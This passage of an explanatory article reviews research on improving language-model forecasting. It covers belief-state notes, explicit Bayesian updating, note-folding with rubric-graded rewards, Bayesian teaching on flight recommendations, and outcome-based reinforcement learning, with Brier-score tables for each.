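One question was whether WorldAtlas.com would display the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the model started at 50% and dropped to 5% after reading that attempts to rename places usually fail. It went up to 65% after finding that President Trump had ordered the change and Google Maps had adopted it. It stayed at 65% until its final answer, when it dropped to 28% because the site used static map images that could take years to update. The answer was no. The other four runs missed the point about static images, and the average forecast was 57%.

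Murphy notes that no new search result caused the final drop in the model's probability. The model already had the signs of static maps, but they did not affect its probability until it had to give a final forecast. Writing down the probability showed the delay but did not prevent it.

Murphy measured the benefit by running the same system with and without the belief state. The table shows the results on about 200 prediction-market questions, converted to ordinary Brier scores.

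| Model | Without belief state | With belief state |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.045 | 0.025 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.044 | 0.028 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.038 | 0.041 |

The market price alone scored 0.034. Both Gemini models did worse than the price in their prompts without a belief state and better than it with a belief state, although that lead could be luck. The slight decline for GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant. On questions generated from data such as share prices, the belief state made little difference to any model.

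Part of the gain came from less noise. The standard deviation between runs of Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 9.4 to 3.0 percentage points on average. Random error adds its variance to the expected Brier score, and averaging five runs divides that variance by five, so the expected improvement is

(0.094² − 0.030²) / 5 = 0.0016.

This is less than a tenth of the total gain of 0.020. The true share could be several times larger if a few questions account for most of the variation, but noise probably doesn't explain the whole gain. The belief state may also have led to better searches, but Murphy could not test this.

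### Applying Bayes' rule explicitly

Murphy also tried calculating each revision with Bayes' rule, to see whether this would give the evidence a better weight. After each search, Gemini 3 Flash rated from 0 to 10 how typical the results would be if the event were going to happen. In a separate prompt, it rated how typical they would be if the event were not. The estimated likelihood ratio was

(first rating + 0.5) / (second rating + 0.5).

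For example, ratings of 8 and 5 give a likelihood ratio of 8.5/5.5, or about 1.5. Successive searches often return overlapping evidence, so Murphy reduced every log likelihood ratio by the same factor.

On 80 questions, the best version of this method had a Brier score of 0.117. That was better than the starting probabilities, which scored 0.136, but worse than the probabilities the model wrote in its belief state using the same search results, which scored 0.088. The method's arithmetic was correct, but it relied on poor estimates of how strong the evidence was. The best version multiplied each log likelihood ratio by only 0.35, and Murphy chose that number using the same 80 questions, so the score of 0.117 overstates the method's accuracy. Asking the model directly for a likelihood ratio worked even worse, because its answers were inflated and often pointed in the wrong direction.

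### Starting again from the notes

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, by Jingyi Chai and colleagues, describes a system that replaces a model's search results with the model's own notes. When the model finishes one line of inquiry, it uses a "fold" tool to record its probabilities and reasoning, the evidence, a summary of its searches and a list of what to look for next. The system then clears the pages the model has read, and the model continues with only the question and its notes. It typically folds about four times per question.

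Discarding old material does no obvious harm. On 92 questions, Murphy's system scored slightly better when it kept only the latest belief state and search result than when it kept the full history, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Chai and colleagues tested their system on 126 Polymarket questions with Qwen3.6, an open model with 35 billion parameters. They then trained the model, first to imitate examples of research that used the fold tool, and then with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training makes high-scoring ones more likely.

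| Version | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search | 0.221 |
| With folding, untrained | 0.193 |
| With folding, after imitation | 0.162 |
| With folding, after imitation and reinforcement learning | 0.147 |
| Market price | 0.134 |

Folding improved the untrained model's score by 0.028. By the earlier sample-size calculation, reliably detecting a gain that small would take about 280 questions, so the benefit of folding alone is uncertain. Detecting the full improvement of 0.074 would take only about 110.

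The benefit of folding also depended on the training method. The version in the table used PPO, which trains a second network to predict rewards and reinforces attempts that beat the prediction. Without folding, the model scored about 0.238 after PPO training, worse than before training. Folding made little difference with GRPO, which compares several attempts at the same question with each other. The model scored 0.160 with folding and about 0.162 without it. The versions without folding also skipped the imitation stage, which makes the effect of folding harder to isolate.

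### Rewarding the reasoning

Most reinforcement learning for forecasting bases the reward on the outcome of the event. Chai and colleagues rewarded the reasoning instead, partly because outcomes can take weeks or months to be known. They also examined 150 runs on 30 live questions for errors such as overstating evidence or revising a probability without enough support. Runs with errors predicted the right outcome about as often as runs without them, so rewarding correct predictions would often reinforce bad reasoning.

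Another interpretation is that these errors do little damage. Thirty questions are too few to tell whether this is true, and counting right answers can miss errors that make a probability too high or too low without changing which outcome seems more likely.

In the new training, another language model graded each stage of the forecasting model's research without knowing the outcome. The grader was instructed to assess the search, evidence, reasoning, probabilities and notes, including whether repeated reports were wrongly treated as independent support and whether each revision was in proportion to the new evidence. The forecasting model could get full marks for leaving its forecast unchanged if it found nothing important. A serious fault, such as an invented fact, made the whole reward negative.

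This approach directly targets the weight that a model gives to evidence, but it relies on the grader's opinion of what that weight should be. The researchers did not compare the size of the revisions with an independent standard. Between the first and last belief states, the PPO model's Brier score improved on both the Polymarket questions (from 0.177 to 0.147) and ForecastBench. On ForecastBench, however, the GRPO model became more confident without becoming more accurate. Its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9%, while its Brier score worsened from 0.176 to 0.183.

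### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Researchers don't have to rely on a grader's opinion when a task is simple enough for them to calculate the right answer. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) uses such a task, in which a model recommends flights to a simulated customer with fixed preferences about price, duration, departure time and number of stops. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the customer chose.

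An ideal reasoner starts by treating all 624 possible sets of customer preferences as equally likely, then applies Bayes' rule after each choice the customer makes. It predicted 58% of the customer's choices among new flights after one round and 81% after five. Gemma 2 9B predicted 37% at both stages, barely better than picking at random. People improved from 39% to 47%.

Qiu and colleagues then trained some copies of three small models on the correct answers and others on the ideal reasoner's recommendations, including the mistaken ones. The table shows the models' accuracy after five rounds.

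| Model | Untrained | Taught with correct answers | Taught by the ideal reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |

The ideal reasoner's mistakes were probably useful because the early rounds provided too little evidence for anyone to deduce the customer's choice. Its recommendations show what the evidence supports at each stage, whereas the correct answers often cannot be inferred from that evidence.

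This study measured updating as well as accuracy. The models taught by the ideal reasoner matched its recommendations about 80% of the time. Qiu and colleagues also checked whether Gemma learned more from more informative choices. For example, a customer's choice between two flights reveals more about their attitude to price if the flights differ only in price than if they differ in every way. The untrained model was not sensitive to how informative a choice was, and the model taught by the ideal reasoner was the most sensitive.

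Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotel recommendations and from 54% to 73% on real products in a simulated shop, where the researchers could not build an ideal reasoner. But they did not test forecasts of world events. A shopper's preferences stay the same from one round to the next, and each choice is clearly relevant, which is rarely true of the news.

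### Learning from outcomes

*ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used real outcomes to train the open model GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events. The model searched for news and made forecasts on several dates for each of 1,028 past events from Forecast-Dojo, and received a reward for each forecast based on its Brier score. The researchers then tested the model on later events from Forecast-Dojo and from a second benchmark, FutureX. Like the earlier Forecast-Dojo results, these scores cover all possible outcomes, so they are not comparable with the other Brier scores above.

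| Version of GLM-4.5-Air | Forecast-Dojo | FutureX |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.731 | 0.612 |
| Untrained, with Murphy's belief-state system | 0.671 | 0.592 |
| Trained on one date per event | 0.668 | 0.540 |
| Trained on several dates per event | 0.626 | 0.528 |

Training on several dates rather than one helped most with early forecasts. It improved the Forecast-Dojo score by 0.072 for forecasts made more than two weeks before an event ended, but by only 0.017 for those made in the last three days.

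A better score could mean that the model found better articles or used articles better. To separate these two effects, Ye and colleagues saved the articles that the untrained and trained models had found on Forecast-Dojo and gave each set to both models, without letting them search further.

| Model making the forecast | No articles | Articles found by untrained model | Articles found by trained model |
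|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.801 | 0.702 | 0.686 |
| Trained | 0.765 | 0.642 | 0.628 |

The trained model's articles improved the scores by only about 0.015. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also forecast slightly better with them, so the articles were more useful. Given the same articles, the trained model scored about 0.06 better than the untrained one, but it was already ahead by 0.035 without any articles, perhaps because it was less prone to unjustified confidence. The first set of articles improved the untrained model's score by 0.099 and the trained model's by 0.123, so training increased the benefit of reading the same evidence by about a quarter. Comparing these gains is a more direct test of how well a model uses information than comparing overall accuracy, although it does not show whether any particular revision was the right size.

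GRPO, the training method Ye and colleagues used, normally divides each reward by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, which could make the model overconfident. Suppose the evidence warrants a 70% forecast and the model's attempts vary slightly around 70%. Their Brier scores differ 7/3 times as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so dividing by the standard deviation gives too little weight to the cases in which it doesn't happen. According to the formula Ye and colleagues derive, training then pushes the odds from 7/3 towards (7/3)², a probability of about 84%, and then higher still.

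In their experiments, this division made probabilities too extreme and worsened the Brier score but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. They removed it from the final version.

Ye and colleagues also let the model carry a notebook from one forecast date to the next. It scored 0.630 on Forecast-Dojo and 0.545 on FutureX, slightly worse than when it started afresh each time. They suggest this is because the training rewarded each date separately, so the model got no credit for writing notes that improved its later forecasts.
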